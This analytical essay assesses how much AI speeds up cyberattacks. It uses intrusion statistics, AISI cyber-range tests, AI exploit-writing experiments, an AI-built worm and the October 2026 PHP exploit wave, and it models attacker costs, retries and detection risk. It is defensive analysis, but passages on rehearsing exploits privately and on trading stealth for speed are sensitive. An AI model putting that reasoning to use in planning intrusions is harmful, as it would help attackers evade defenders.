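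This is the most important step in Hutchins's argument and the easiest to question. If attackers don't automate because the cost outweighs the gain, AI weakens that reason by making automation cheaper, since it can write the script or do the job itself. His conclusion then follows only if the gain is so close to zero that attackers wouldn't want automation even if it were nearly free. That could be true of a group with more victims than it can handle, but it is unlikely for a newcomer who has none.

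He also points out that criminals can rent almost anything they need, including malware, phishing campaigns, spam and access to company networks. He says they want whatever is good enough and easy to maintain, and that these services are cheaper and more effective than AI tools they would have to run themselves. He gives no prices for the services, but he calculates that human operators would cost less than Mythos per successful break-in. Figures that Lim collected support the wider point that attackers can manage without advanced software. In 2025, 82% of detected intrusions involved no malware, and weaknesses in how organisations manage logins and permissions played a material part in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations.

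But a market in criminal services can spread AI as well as make it unnecessary, because if criminals prefer to buy, only the sellers have to learn to use AI well. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, said that posts about AI on criminal forums rose from 38 in December 2025 to nearly 1,500 in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The 'year of AI'* (2026). Forum posts show interest in AI more than success with it, and Kaiser now works for a company that sells protection against ransomware.

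Hutchins expects this kind of evidence to mislead people, because any attack that uses AI makes headlines while ordinary phishing does not, and readers come to think AI attacks are common. In 2025 security companies and news sites spent weeks covering PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack. Even Transformer's sceptical article presented PromptLock as a troubling development. Hutchins adds that security companies profit from the alarm, and that researchers have told him they disagree with the conclusions marketing departments added to their work.

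Lindsay Kaye, who heads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, gave this case some support in November. She said in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026) that in her current job she had not knowingly taken apart any malware written entirely by AI. But she may have done so without knowing, because some signs of AI authorship, such as tidy comments in the code, disappear when a programmer compiles it into a finished program. Analysts may therefore miss some AI attacks, even though headlines exaggerate them. Kaye mostly works on advertising fraud, which is profitable but doesn't make headlines. AI has partly automated it by making content so easy to produce that campaigns that used to involve tens of apps now involve hundreds.

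In September, Hutchins called AI-automated attacks "extremely rare", which is harder to maintain now. In October, Microsoft said that a China-aligned group had used an AI-powered framework, ARTEX, to automate attacks, and had abused compromised credentials from a backup application (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026)). By early December, the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department had suffered AI-assisted attacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. A handful of prominent cases don't establish how common such attacks are, and "AI-assisted" could mean almost any amount of help. Hutchins promised to be the first to raise the alarm if major AI attacks began, but he didn't say how many attacks would prompt him to do so.

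The Microsoft case also shows why stolen passwords don't make AI useless. A password gets an attacker into a system, but a person or a program still has to do the work there. Those who think partial automation is enough answer the argument from need by saying that cheap labour is valuable because weak targets are plentiful. The NCSC's warning in November about old, tolerated weaknesses fits this reply. Both sides can agree that such weaknesses are widespread, but they disagree about whether attackers were already exploiting as many of them as they wanted to.

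### Schneier on the publicity around Mythos

Bruce Schneier criticised the publicity around Claude Mythos Preview without concluding that AI's limits keep the danger small. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public because of its ability to attack software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it would give selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws first. Six days later, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier called this "very much a PR play" and said it had worked, because reporters were repeating the company's claims without examining them. The security company Aisle had found the same vulnerabilities with older, cheaper, public models.

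In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that its contractors mostly agreed with its Mythos model about how severe the model's findings were, but it had not reported how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. A model that raised thousands of false alarms would still need skilled people to sort through them. A month later, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* on the same site, Schneier added that Mythos was very expensive to run and that Anthropic didn't seem to have the resources for a general release. He also said that hinting at a dangerous model was a good way to raise the company's valuation.

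Schneier still took AI hacking seriously. In the April post where he called the announcement a PR play, he also wrote that everyone who was panicking was right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing. He accepted that the new models could write working exploits without human involvement, and he expected a world in which zero-days are common and many attackers have abilities far beyond their skills.

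These positions are consistent because he is criticising one company's claim to have something unique but warning about AI models in general. Aisle's result makes Anthropic's announcement less impressive, but it also implies greater danger. If cheap public models can find the same flaws, keeping Mythos from the public protects people much less than the announcement implied. The model's unreliability doesn't reassure him much either. He and Lie expected Mythos to do worst on specialised software, such as the software in medical devices and industrial control systems, but warned that it might succeed there if an attacker supplied the missing expertise.

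His view of the timing has changed more than his reasoning. In autumn 2025 he told Transformer that he wasn't worried, but that October he, Adkins and Evron wrote that AI hacking would "change everything". In the Transformer interview he also said he expected defenders to benefit in the long run but called the interim "kind of scary", and he said much the same in May 2026.

Schneier probably goes too far when he denies outright that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). His post, from June, also complained that Anthropic would not release its data, and a reader replied that without the data Schneier couldn't know how Mythos compares either. Schneier himself had written in April that finding a vulnerability and turning it into an attack are different things. Even if he is right about finding flaws, Mythos was well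 ahead of other models at exploiting them on ExploitBench, the test on Chrome's engine.

Hutchins and Schneier make nearly the same complaint about exaggerated publicity but draw opposite conclusions about the danger. A company can exaggerate a real threat to sell something, so the exaggeration is not evidence for or against the threat.

### If AI could break into anything

If a model could break into any system, alone and at no cost, the argument from ability would fail, because its claims about long operations, expert help and defended networks would all be false.

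The argument from need would hold even if a model could hack anything. Suppose the ransomware group described earlier, which can negotiate with only twelve victims a year, can already buy working passwords for sixty firms. That model would let the group enter every firm on the internet, but the group would still collect at most twelve ransoms a year.

A perfect hacking model would weaken this argument. A group that could enter any firm would no longer have to settle for firms with leaked passwords. It would pick the twelve that could pay the most and collect larger ransoms from the same number of victims. The argument is also weaker for attackers who aren't already succeeding. Hutchins says that his reasoning covers state espionage as well as ransomware, but a spy who has failed for years to get into one hardened ministry can't use a leaked password from a cabinet maker instead, and so would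 gain far more from a perfect model.

The argument from need has a different weakness, which has little to do with hacking. If a model could read stolen files and negotiate with five hundred victims at once, but couldn't break into a single computer, it would not affect the argument from ability. But it would remove the staff shortage that limited the group to twelve ransoms a year, so the group would have a use for every break-in it could get.

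## Which steps of an attack hold attackers back

Making one step of an attack faster or cheaper helps attackers only in proportion to that step's share of the operation's total time or cost. Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about which steps take up the largest share, and so about whether AI is speeding up those steps.

In a hypothetical 30-day operation, the attackers spend 20 days writing an exploit and 10 days on everything else, such as studying the target, spreading through its network and copying its files. If AI makes the exploit step 20 times faster, that step takes one day and the operation takes 11. Even if AI makes the step instant, the operation still takes 10 days. Another group breaks into the same target with a stolen password. It doesn't need an exploit, so faster exploit writing doesn't shorten its 10-day operation.

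In general, if a step takes up a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster:

new time = old time × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much one faster part speeds up a whole machine. In the example, *s* is two-thirds, so no value of *k* can make the operation more than three times faster. The attackers would have to speed up the other ten days of work to exceed that limit.

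The share depends on how many victims the attackers use one exploit against. Suppose the group uses its 20-day exploit against 100 firms and spends 10 days on each. The campaign takes 1,020 working days, and getting the exploit instantly would save less than 2% of that time. A spy with a single target would save 20 of 30 days, or two-thirds. This fits the break-even model, in which a cheap exploit made the most difference for software with few users.

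The formula also assumes that the attackers can already do every step. A group with nobody who can write an exploit can't carry out the attack at all, but even a slow AI could change that by writing one.

### Where the cost of an attack lies

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for finding the steps of an attack that have required a lot of money, time or rare expertise. Its authors, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, thought most tests of AI hacking had not looked for these steps. A high score on a hacking puzzle shows that a model has a skill, but not that attackers lacked it. The researchers thought the main risk was that AI would make those difficult steps easy.

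They began by choosing a set of typical attack chains, which they compared to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, a public database of major incidents, and records from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. They wanted attacks that were common, did serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They settled on seven types:

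- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which attacks the database behind a website
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- attacks with zero-days

Mandiant's reconstructions of real break-ins provided a list of candidate bottlenecks, which differ greatly between types of attack. In a zero-day attack, the hard parts include finding the flaw and writing a reliable exploit before anyone patches it. In phishing, the hard parts are gathering information about the target, preparing the malicious file or link, and getting it to the victim. In a denial-of-service attack, one hard part is generating enough traffic. An AI that excelled at writing exploits would make zero-day attacks far easier but would help much less with the other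 two.

Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach. Each expert took two cases and estimated the working days and direct expenses each phase would require if a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

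| Phase | What the attacker does | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Builds the malware and prepares the exploit | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data, locks files or causes damage | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to run code | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
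| Delivery | Gets the malicious code to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | Directs the malware from outside | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The shares add up to roughly 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 cases. The dollar figures are less stable, since leaving out the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020 lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share to 11%.

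If these shares held for a typical attack, an AI that made weaponization free would cut the attack's cost by about 36%. An attacker with a fixed budget could then afford roughly 1.6 times as many attacks. That gain is useful but limited, and it overstates what automating exploit writing alone would save, because weaponization also includes building the malware. If reconnaissance became free as well, the same budget would pay for 2.2 times as many attacks as before. The gain grows faster as more phases become cheap, which supports the view that partial automation is enough, provided AI gets good at several expensive steps.

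The estimates are of little use for judging a break-in at a firm like the cabinet maker, because the researchers chose cases with exceptional impact. For each case, one or two people, all from one company, judged what a Google employee would have needed, and the real attackers may have spent their time quite differently. The high salary matters less than it seems to, because it raises the cost of every phase in proportion to the working time.

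The researchers then picked tests for the skills needed to get past the bottlenecks. They used 50 unpublished puzzles from the security company Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The last stage was to run the tests and estimate how much cheaper AI makes each phase. The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, could issue up to 30 commands per puzzle. It solved 11 puzzles: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

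It did best at avoiding detection, where it succeeded 40% of the time, and at developing malware, where it succeeded 30% of the time. Its success rate was 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. It often got the syntax of commands wrong or kept trying small variations of a plan that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale.

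Those scores are now out of date. About a year later, Claude Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits in the Firefox experiment, so the best models are now good at exploit writing, the Gemini model's weakest area. The method is still useful, because what a phase costs without AI doesn't depend on which model is tested. But its last stage is unfinished. The researchers wanted to score how much money AI saves at each phase, but they published solve rates and a heat map of possible savings instead. A model that solves 30% of malware puzzles might save an attacker 30% of the work on malware, or almost none if an expert has to check everything it writes.

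### How intruders get in

Records of real break-ins show how often attackers used an exploit to get in. The NCSC review's figure of 88%, which ITPro reported, is weaker evidence for the limits view than it seems, because it combines four ordinary ways into large organisations. Attackers may need an exploit for two of them, attacks on public-facing applications and on remote services. For the other two, phishing and misused accounts, a deceived employee or a working password can be enough. The figure doesn't show how the incidents divide between the four.

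The same review found that even state-linked intrusions often used flaws that had a patch the victim had not installed, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). An attacker still needs an exploit for a known flaw, but someone else may already have written it.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) breaks down intrusions by how the intruder got in. It draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, and the percentages cover cases in which investigators could identify the route. A dash means that Mandiant gave no separate figure.

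| How the intrusion began | All cases | Ransomware | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | – | 23% |
| Foothold made by another group | 10% | 30% | – |
| Stolen passwords or other credentials | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Malicious or compromised websites | 8% | 10% | – |
| Email phishing | 6% | – | 15% |
| Insider | 6% | – | 14% |
| Compromise of another company | 5% | – | 17% |
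| Guessed passwords (brute force) | – | 20% | – |
| Other | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Exploits have been the most common way in for six years running, but nearly three-quarters of the ransomware cases and almost all the cloud cases began some other way. Writing exploits faster would not have sped up the entry in any of those cases.

Even the 32% overstates how often attackers had to find a new flaw, because Mandiant counts the use of any catalogued vulnerability, old or new. The three flaws it saw exploited most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and all three probably began as zero-days. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before SAP patched it in April, and six more used it afterwards. At least two groups used the Microsoft flaw before its patch, and three more used it afterwards. The later groups did not have to discover the flaws, because the patches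 had made their existence public.

A more serious problem with using these figures to argue that exploits don't hold attackers back is that they describe what attackers did at 2025 prices. A group may buy passwords because it needs nothing else, or because exploits cost too much. If cost is the reason, the group would use more exploits once they became cheap, and exploits' share in the table would rise.

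For ransomware groups, lack of need is probably the better explanation, since they have so many other ways in. Mandiant tracks dozens of groups that specialise in gaining access to many organisations at once and then selling that access or handing it on. The share of ransomware cases that began with such access doubled from 15% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Buyers in that market already have plenty of potential victims, though they might still welcome a cheap exploit for a rich target if nobody is selling access to it.

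The table also includes a step, voice phishing, where AI could help attackers more than it does by writing exploits. In voice phishing, an attacker calls an employee or a help desk and talks them into giving up access. Email phishing fell from 22% of cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing became the second most common method overall and the most common in the cloud. Mandiant notes that these calls take a live person who can steer the conversation, whereas email phishing often relies on volume. The number of calls a gang can make is therefore limited by how many callers it has. An AI that could hold those conversations convincingly would remove that limit, even if it couldn't find or exploit software flaws.

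### How quickly intruders spread

The best-known measure of attackers' speed once they are inside is breakout time, which is how long they take to get beyond their first foothold. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest at 27 seconds. Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* gives earlier averages of 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 in 2024. CrowdStrike calls the change from 2024 to 2025 a 65% increase in speed, which means a 40% cut in time.

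In a press release, CrowdStrike linked the fall in breakout times to AI. Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech, replies that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and that CrowdStrike offers little evidence that AI caused the later decline. CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI, but without knowing what share of all attacks those adversaries carry out, nobody can tell how far they could have moved the average.

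Suppose attackers without AI still took 48 minutes on average to break out in 2025, and attackers with AI took no time. The AI users would then have to account for about 40% of intrusions to bring the average down to 29 minutes. Breaking out always takes some time, so the true share would have to be higher. This is hard to reconcile with Mandiant's judgement that 2025 was not a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

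Another explanation is a change in how criminals work together. In *M-Trends 2026*, his summary of Mandiant's data, company vice president Jurgen Kutscher (2026) reports that the median time between one group breaking in and another taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Sellers of access increasingly install the buyer's malware during the original break-in, so the buyer can start work immediately. This hand-off is different from breakout, but a group whose tools are already in place will probably spread sooner, and it doesn't need AI to do so.

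Still, Hutchins's point about timing is weaker than it looks. The graph he relies on starts in 2021, so only the change from 2021 to 2022 came before ChatGPT. He also describes the decline as steady. It looks steady in minutes, since the average fell by about 17 minutes a year between 2021 and 2024 and by 19 minutes in 2025, but in percentage terms it seems to have sped up, from about 21% a year to 40%. AI could also have contributed later to a decline that began before ChatGPT. If an attacker used a chatbot to write a script the week before a break-in, investigators would find little sign of it.

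The decline also fits poorly with another of his claims, that attackers succeed so often that automating the work inside a network isn't worth their time. Breakout times have fallen by 70% in four years, so some attackers have found a reason to work faster. On present evidence, AI may have contributed to the fall in 2025, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

A shorter breakout time helps attackers because they are racing the defenders, not because it saves them work. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the median time from the first sign of an intruder to discovery was nine days, so saving 19 minutes barely changes the total. Measuring each step only by its share of that total therefore misses the value of a quick breakout.

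But extra speed helps an intruder only if it lets them finish before the defender reacts. An intruder who needs 29 minutes instead of 98 gains only against a firm that would react somewhere in between, say within an hour. MalwareTech describes organisations that take days to get from an alert to containment, which is too slow to stop either intruder.

### Which attackers need exploits

The difficulty of writing exploits hardly holds back criminals who get in by logging in, so an AI that writes perfect exploits would help them little. One group in Mandiant's records logs in remotely with stolen or guessed passwords, then deploys the Qilin ransomware. Another, which overlaps with the gang known as Scattered Spider, calls help desks and asks for password resets. North Korean IT workers use false or stolen identities to get hired, and in the cases Mandiant investigated they went unnoticed for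 a median of about four months.

For groups that rely on known flaws, an exploit's usefulness depends mainly on how soon it is ready. Mandiant tracks one group that breaks into firewalls and similar devices through known vulnerabilities and then installs Akira, the ransomware Mandiant saw most often in 2025. Once a manufacturer releases a patch, such a group can exploit the flaw only until its victims install the patch. The cabinet maker had left its patch uninstalled for two months, so an exploit that took 20 days to write would have worked. A firm that patches within two weeks would have been safe from that exploit, but not from one that took a day. Writing exploits faster therefore saves these groups work and also lets them attack more careful firms. The benefit is smaller when somebody has already published an exploit, because anyone can then use it immediately.

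Exploit writing is a bottleneck for attackers, including some criminals, who depend on flaws that nobody has patched. In 2025 a group that Google suspects of belonging to FIN11, a long-established criminal gang, appears to have used a zero-day in Oracle's business software to steal documents from many companies. It sent extortion emails in September. Mandiant calls this the gang's usual pattern. A group that works this way needs a new flaw for each campaign, because the software's maker patches the old one.

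State espionage groups also have to keep finding new ways in when they attack systems for which nobody is selling a password. Many of them can already write exploits, so AI mostly lets them attack more targets or replace a lost exploit sooner. They are also less likely than attackers who start later to be stopped by a patch. Kutscher estimates that, on average, attackers start exploiting a vulnerability about seven days before its patch exists.

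Beginners who cannot write an exploit have the most to gain at this step because, unlike a state, they would go from having no exploit to having one. But a beginner with some money could already have bought a password or a foothold, and the rest of the attack would be just as hard afterwards. For beginners, an AI-written exploit mostly adds access to targets that the criminal market doesn't supply, such as the users of obscure programs.

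## How much failure an attacker can afford

Even where AI takes over a step that holds attackers back, it will often fail at it. Those failures may not matter much if the attacker loses only a few dollars and can try again, but a single failure might also lose the attacker the only target worth having.

### Retries and detection

Suppose an AI agent succeeds at a step with probability *p* each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

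chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and 97% in ten. An attacker who can make ten attempts is therefore nearly as well off with this agent as with a reliable one.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, though. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 30% of medium-difficulty tasks against current, real software. Retries help a lot if the model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, but they are useless if it always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

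A failure can also end the campaign. Suppose that on each attempt the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the defenders catch it and throw it out with probability *d*, and otherwise it can try again. Sooner or later one of the first two things happens, so:

chance of eventual success = *p* / (*p* + *d*)

When *p* is 30%, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds 75% of the time if *d* is 10%, but only 33% of the time if *d* is 60%. An intrusion usually has several such steps, and an attacker with a 75% chance at each of four steps has a 32% chance of completing them all.

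The result depends only on the ratio of *d* to *p*, so halving the chance of getting caught helps an attacker exactly as much as doubling the chance of success.

An attacker who doesn't care which firms they breach doesn't need to retry failed attacks. With a 2% success rate, attacking 10,000 separate firms leads to 200 breaches on average. If one firm detects the attack, the other 9,999 are no safer unless that firm shares what it learned.

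### Work that attackers can do in private

Exploit writing is well suited to repeated attempts. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with different defences and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. An Opus run that used its full budget cost about $30. The successful run on the hardest task took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents working on it at the same time.

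Heelan thinks a task is ready for this kind of mass production when an agent can search for solutions and there is a fast, accurate way to check them, both without human help. An attacker can install a copy of the target program, run the exploit against it and see at once whether the program does something it shouldn't be able to do, without anyone else learning about the failures.

A search for flaws can also succeed even if most attempts fail. *AI Can Hack Everything?* (Ivezic, 2026) recounts that Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system, and got several dozen findings for under $20,000. Most runs presumably found nothing, but they cost less than $20 each on average.

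An intruder inside somebody else's network has less room for failure. They have to work out how to spread, keep access and take data on the real systems, where one wrong move can alert the defenders and ruin the operation. Heelan says his experiments provide less evidence about these tasks. He compares them to the work of engineers who keep a company's live systems running, where an agent can't retry after deleting the main database. If companies start selling agents that do that work without human help, he argues, similar agents can probably do much of an intruder's job. QuickJS is also at least ten times less complex than the equivalent engine in Chrome or Firefox, though Mythos has since written exploits for both browsers' engines.

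Attackers can do some of the work in private by rehearsing on a copy of the target. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a public challenge in October 2026 to break into a server and take a Bitcoin key. Claude Mythos 5.1 identified the server's software, built a near-identical copy and had an exploit working on the copy in under two hours. It then failed on the real server because other contestants' attempts kept crashing the server.

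### When somebody is watching

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its objectives without defenders, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with them. On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the most effective defence cut this share from 100% to zero.

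Detection doesn't explain the whole result, because the defenders also strengthened the machines during the attack, so they lowered *p* as well as raising *d*. An alarm also counts towards *d* only if somebody acts on it in time. On a simulated company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times as fast as the larger one did, but then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

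Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech, makes a similar complaint about human security teams. A team may wipe the machine that triggered the alarm without noticing that the intruder has moved to another, or leave a stolen password working, which lets the intruder return. He recommends having the most reliable alarms automatically cut off a machine and lock its accounts.

### The price of an attempt

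Hutchins also tried to work out what an AI break-in costs. He started from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which the model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. It could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so the test measured *p* with *d* at zero.

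Hutchins priced each attempt at $2,500 to $12,500, depending on what share of the tokens the model wrote rather than read, since written tokens cost more. Three in ten attempts succeeded, so each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. He concluded that a criminal could easily hire several people for that money.

Hutchins didn't say what those people would charge, but AISI estimated that the same job would take a human expert 20 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the expert would cost $2,000, so people were clearly cheaper on his figures.

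His figures were probably too high. They come to $25 per million tokens if the model only reads and $125 if it only writes, and agents mostly read. When Hacktron had Mythos 5.1 adapt an exploit to a new server, 99% of the roughly 40 million tokens were text the model read, and the work cost $100, or about $2.50 per million. Mythos 5.1 is a later model and may have a lower price. AI companies also give large discounts on text that a model has already processed, and agents resend such text many times. At $2.50 per million, a full attempt would cost $250 and a success about $830. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a later result of six successes in ten on the same network, which would halve the cost per success.

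More recent cost figures are available for GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster of the two OpenAI models that took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

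The $8,000 and $168 figures are for different tasks. That network was better protected than the one in the Mythos test, but the model had a narrower goal, which was to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face. Even so, $168 for 15.4 hours is about $11 an hour, and a skilled intruder would surely charge more, so Hutchins's claim that people are cheaper no longer looks reliable.

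Neither price includes what an attacker loses when defenders notice a failed attempt. The earlier formula for the expected gain from an attack, *p* × *V* − *C*, can include that loss:

expected gain = *p* × *V* − *C* − *d* × *L*

Here *V* is the value of the target, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and *L* is what the attacker loses if defenders catch it. In the earlier example, an agent spent $100 per target, succeeded one time in fifty and profited on any target worth more than $5,000. Suppose defenders also catch one attempt in ten, and each time the group loses $2,000 in servers and tools that defenders now recognise. The group then profits only on targets worth more than $15,000. For a spy agency, *L* could be access that took years to build, a loss that cheaper tokens would not reduce.

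### Giving up stealth for speed

Attackers currently accept a high risk of detection when they use agentic offensive frameworks, which let AI models run hacking tools, read the results and choose the next step. These frameworks are fast but leave plenty of forensic evidence, including recognisable identifiers and traces in the code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's account of Google's November report. Google has already written rules to detect one of them, ARTEX, so an attacker who uses it carelessly against one firm may be easier to catch at the next.

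The trade can still be worthwhile. Suppose a careful human intruder has a 10% chance each hour of reaching the goal (*p*) and a 10% chance of getting caught (*d*), which makes the overall chance of success 50%. A framework that is five times as likely to succeed in any hour, and three times as likely to get caught, succeeds about 63% of the time. Speed improves the attacker's overall chance when it raises *p* by a larger factor than *d*.

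Whether speed helps an intruder who sets off alerts depends on how the defenders work. If someone reads the alerts every morning, they come too late to stop an intruder who finishes overnight. If a suspicious action automatically disconnects the machine, working faster only gets the intruder disconnected sooner. TechRadar reports findings from the security company GreyNoise that, in one campaign in August 2026, an attacker who probably used AI went from a foothold to control of a victim's whole network within minutes. Few human teams could have responded in time. An attentive team would have had far longer to respond to GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15 hours.

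Google expects espionage groups that depend on stealth to use the frameworks selectively, because the models invent details and the tools' activity is easy to detect. It also expects these attacks to become stealthier and more sophisticated, so these weaknesses may not last.

### The PHP patches of October 2026

The two PHP flaws that researchers found with AI's help show what happens when attackers can make almost unlimited attempts but have few exploits that work. After the patches came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploit demonstrations appeared online, which TechRadar reports were broken and probably AI-made. Defenders had to check or dismiss them while looking for signs of real attacks, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*.

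The traffic was just as confusing. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws in little more than a day, from roughly 3,200 internet addresses. About a third of the requests were labelled as defensive checks. Defenders also shared two patterns meant to identify the attacks, but in the hour Fastly measured, at least 98.6% of the matches for each came from a different, older campaign. A failed attempt and a successful one can look the same from outside because both may crash part of PHP, so a site's owner had to search the server's records to find out which had happened.

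Broken exploits were already taking up defenders' time before October. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the security company VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and analyses by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. VulnCheck accepted about 45% of the new exploits posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, down from around 51%. It rejected the others most often because they contained no exploit code, and next most often because they were AI-made fakes. Peterson warns that many commercial security products import these listings without checking them, so a worthless file can look to a customer like a new danger.

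An attacker who posts or launches a broken exploit bears almost none of this burden. But broken and fake exploits get in attackers' way too. A beginner who downloads a fake exploit gets nothing useful or, if the fake is a trap, malware.

The millions of attempts don't seem to have produced many break-ins. Information Age reported that some worked on decoy servers but that there were few known breaches. The retry formula allows for this, because if *p* is zero, a million attempts achieve no more than one. Hacktron found that many of the circulating exploits didn't work and that the working ones had to be adapted to each server's setup. It gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to another server. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, at costs of $100 and $131. The other three, all open-weight models, each failed after more than 18 hours, although one had an exploit that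 worked on its own local copy. Hacktron suggests that criminals mostly have access only to models like those three.

This is good evidence that quantity can't replace a missing ability, but weaker evidence that the danger has passed. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Information Age that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that 73% of PHP installations online were running versions that were no longer supported. Attackers will have a long time to try again with better exploits.

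### Which targets tolerate error

An attacker can tolerate a very unreliable tool when attacking many poorly monitored targets. The cabinet maker's server already receives automated break-in attempts all day, so nobody would notice one more failure.

The attempts do have to be cheap. At $168 each, 10,000 attempts would cost $1.68 million, and with a 2% success rate the attacker would spend $8,400 per victim. Few small firms are worth that much to a criminal. Ivezic argues that tailored AI attacks on everybody would need more computing power than exists. He thinks an attacker would do better to use an advanced model once to build a worm that spreads by itself.

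In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built a worm with an open-weight model running on a single graphics chip. On three machines with recently published flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The 26 failures mattered little because no one was watching the test network. The worm needed about five days to reach half of the network's 33 machines, which is slow enough for even an ordinary security team to notice and stop it.

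A spy who needs secrets from one particular ministry can't make many mistakes in its network, because a single alarm can end the operation and no other ministry has the same secrets. The spy can still use an unreliable AI to prepare, running a thousand failed attempts at an exploit on private machines before trying one on the ministry. After the break-in, the AI has to be reliable and quiet, and the frameworks Google examined were still noisy.

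## How close AI is to breaking into well-defended systems

The argument from ability now rests on targets like the spy's ministry. In autumn 2025 its proponents could also point to much weaker networks, because AI lost track during long attacks even there. AISI's tests are a useful record of what has changed since. AISI began testing models' hacking in 2023 and has made the tests harder as the models improved, moving from questions for a chatbot to short hacking puzzles and then to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers or defenders.

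### Two networks without defenders

The Last Ones, the cyber range AISI used to test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI's experts planted vulnerabilities that form a 32-step route to control of the whole network. The model starts with a foothold in the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can get in.

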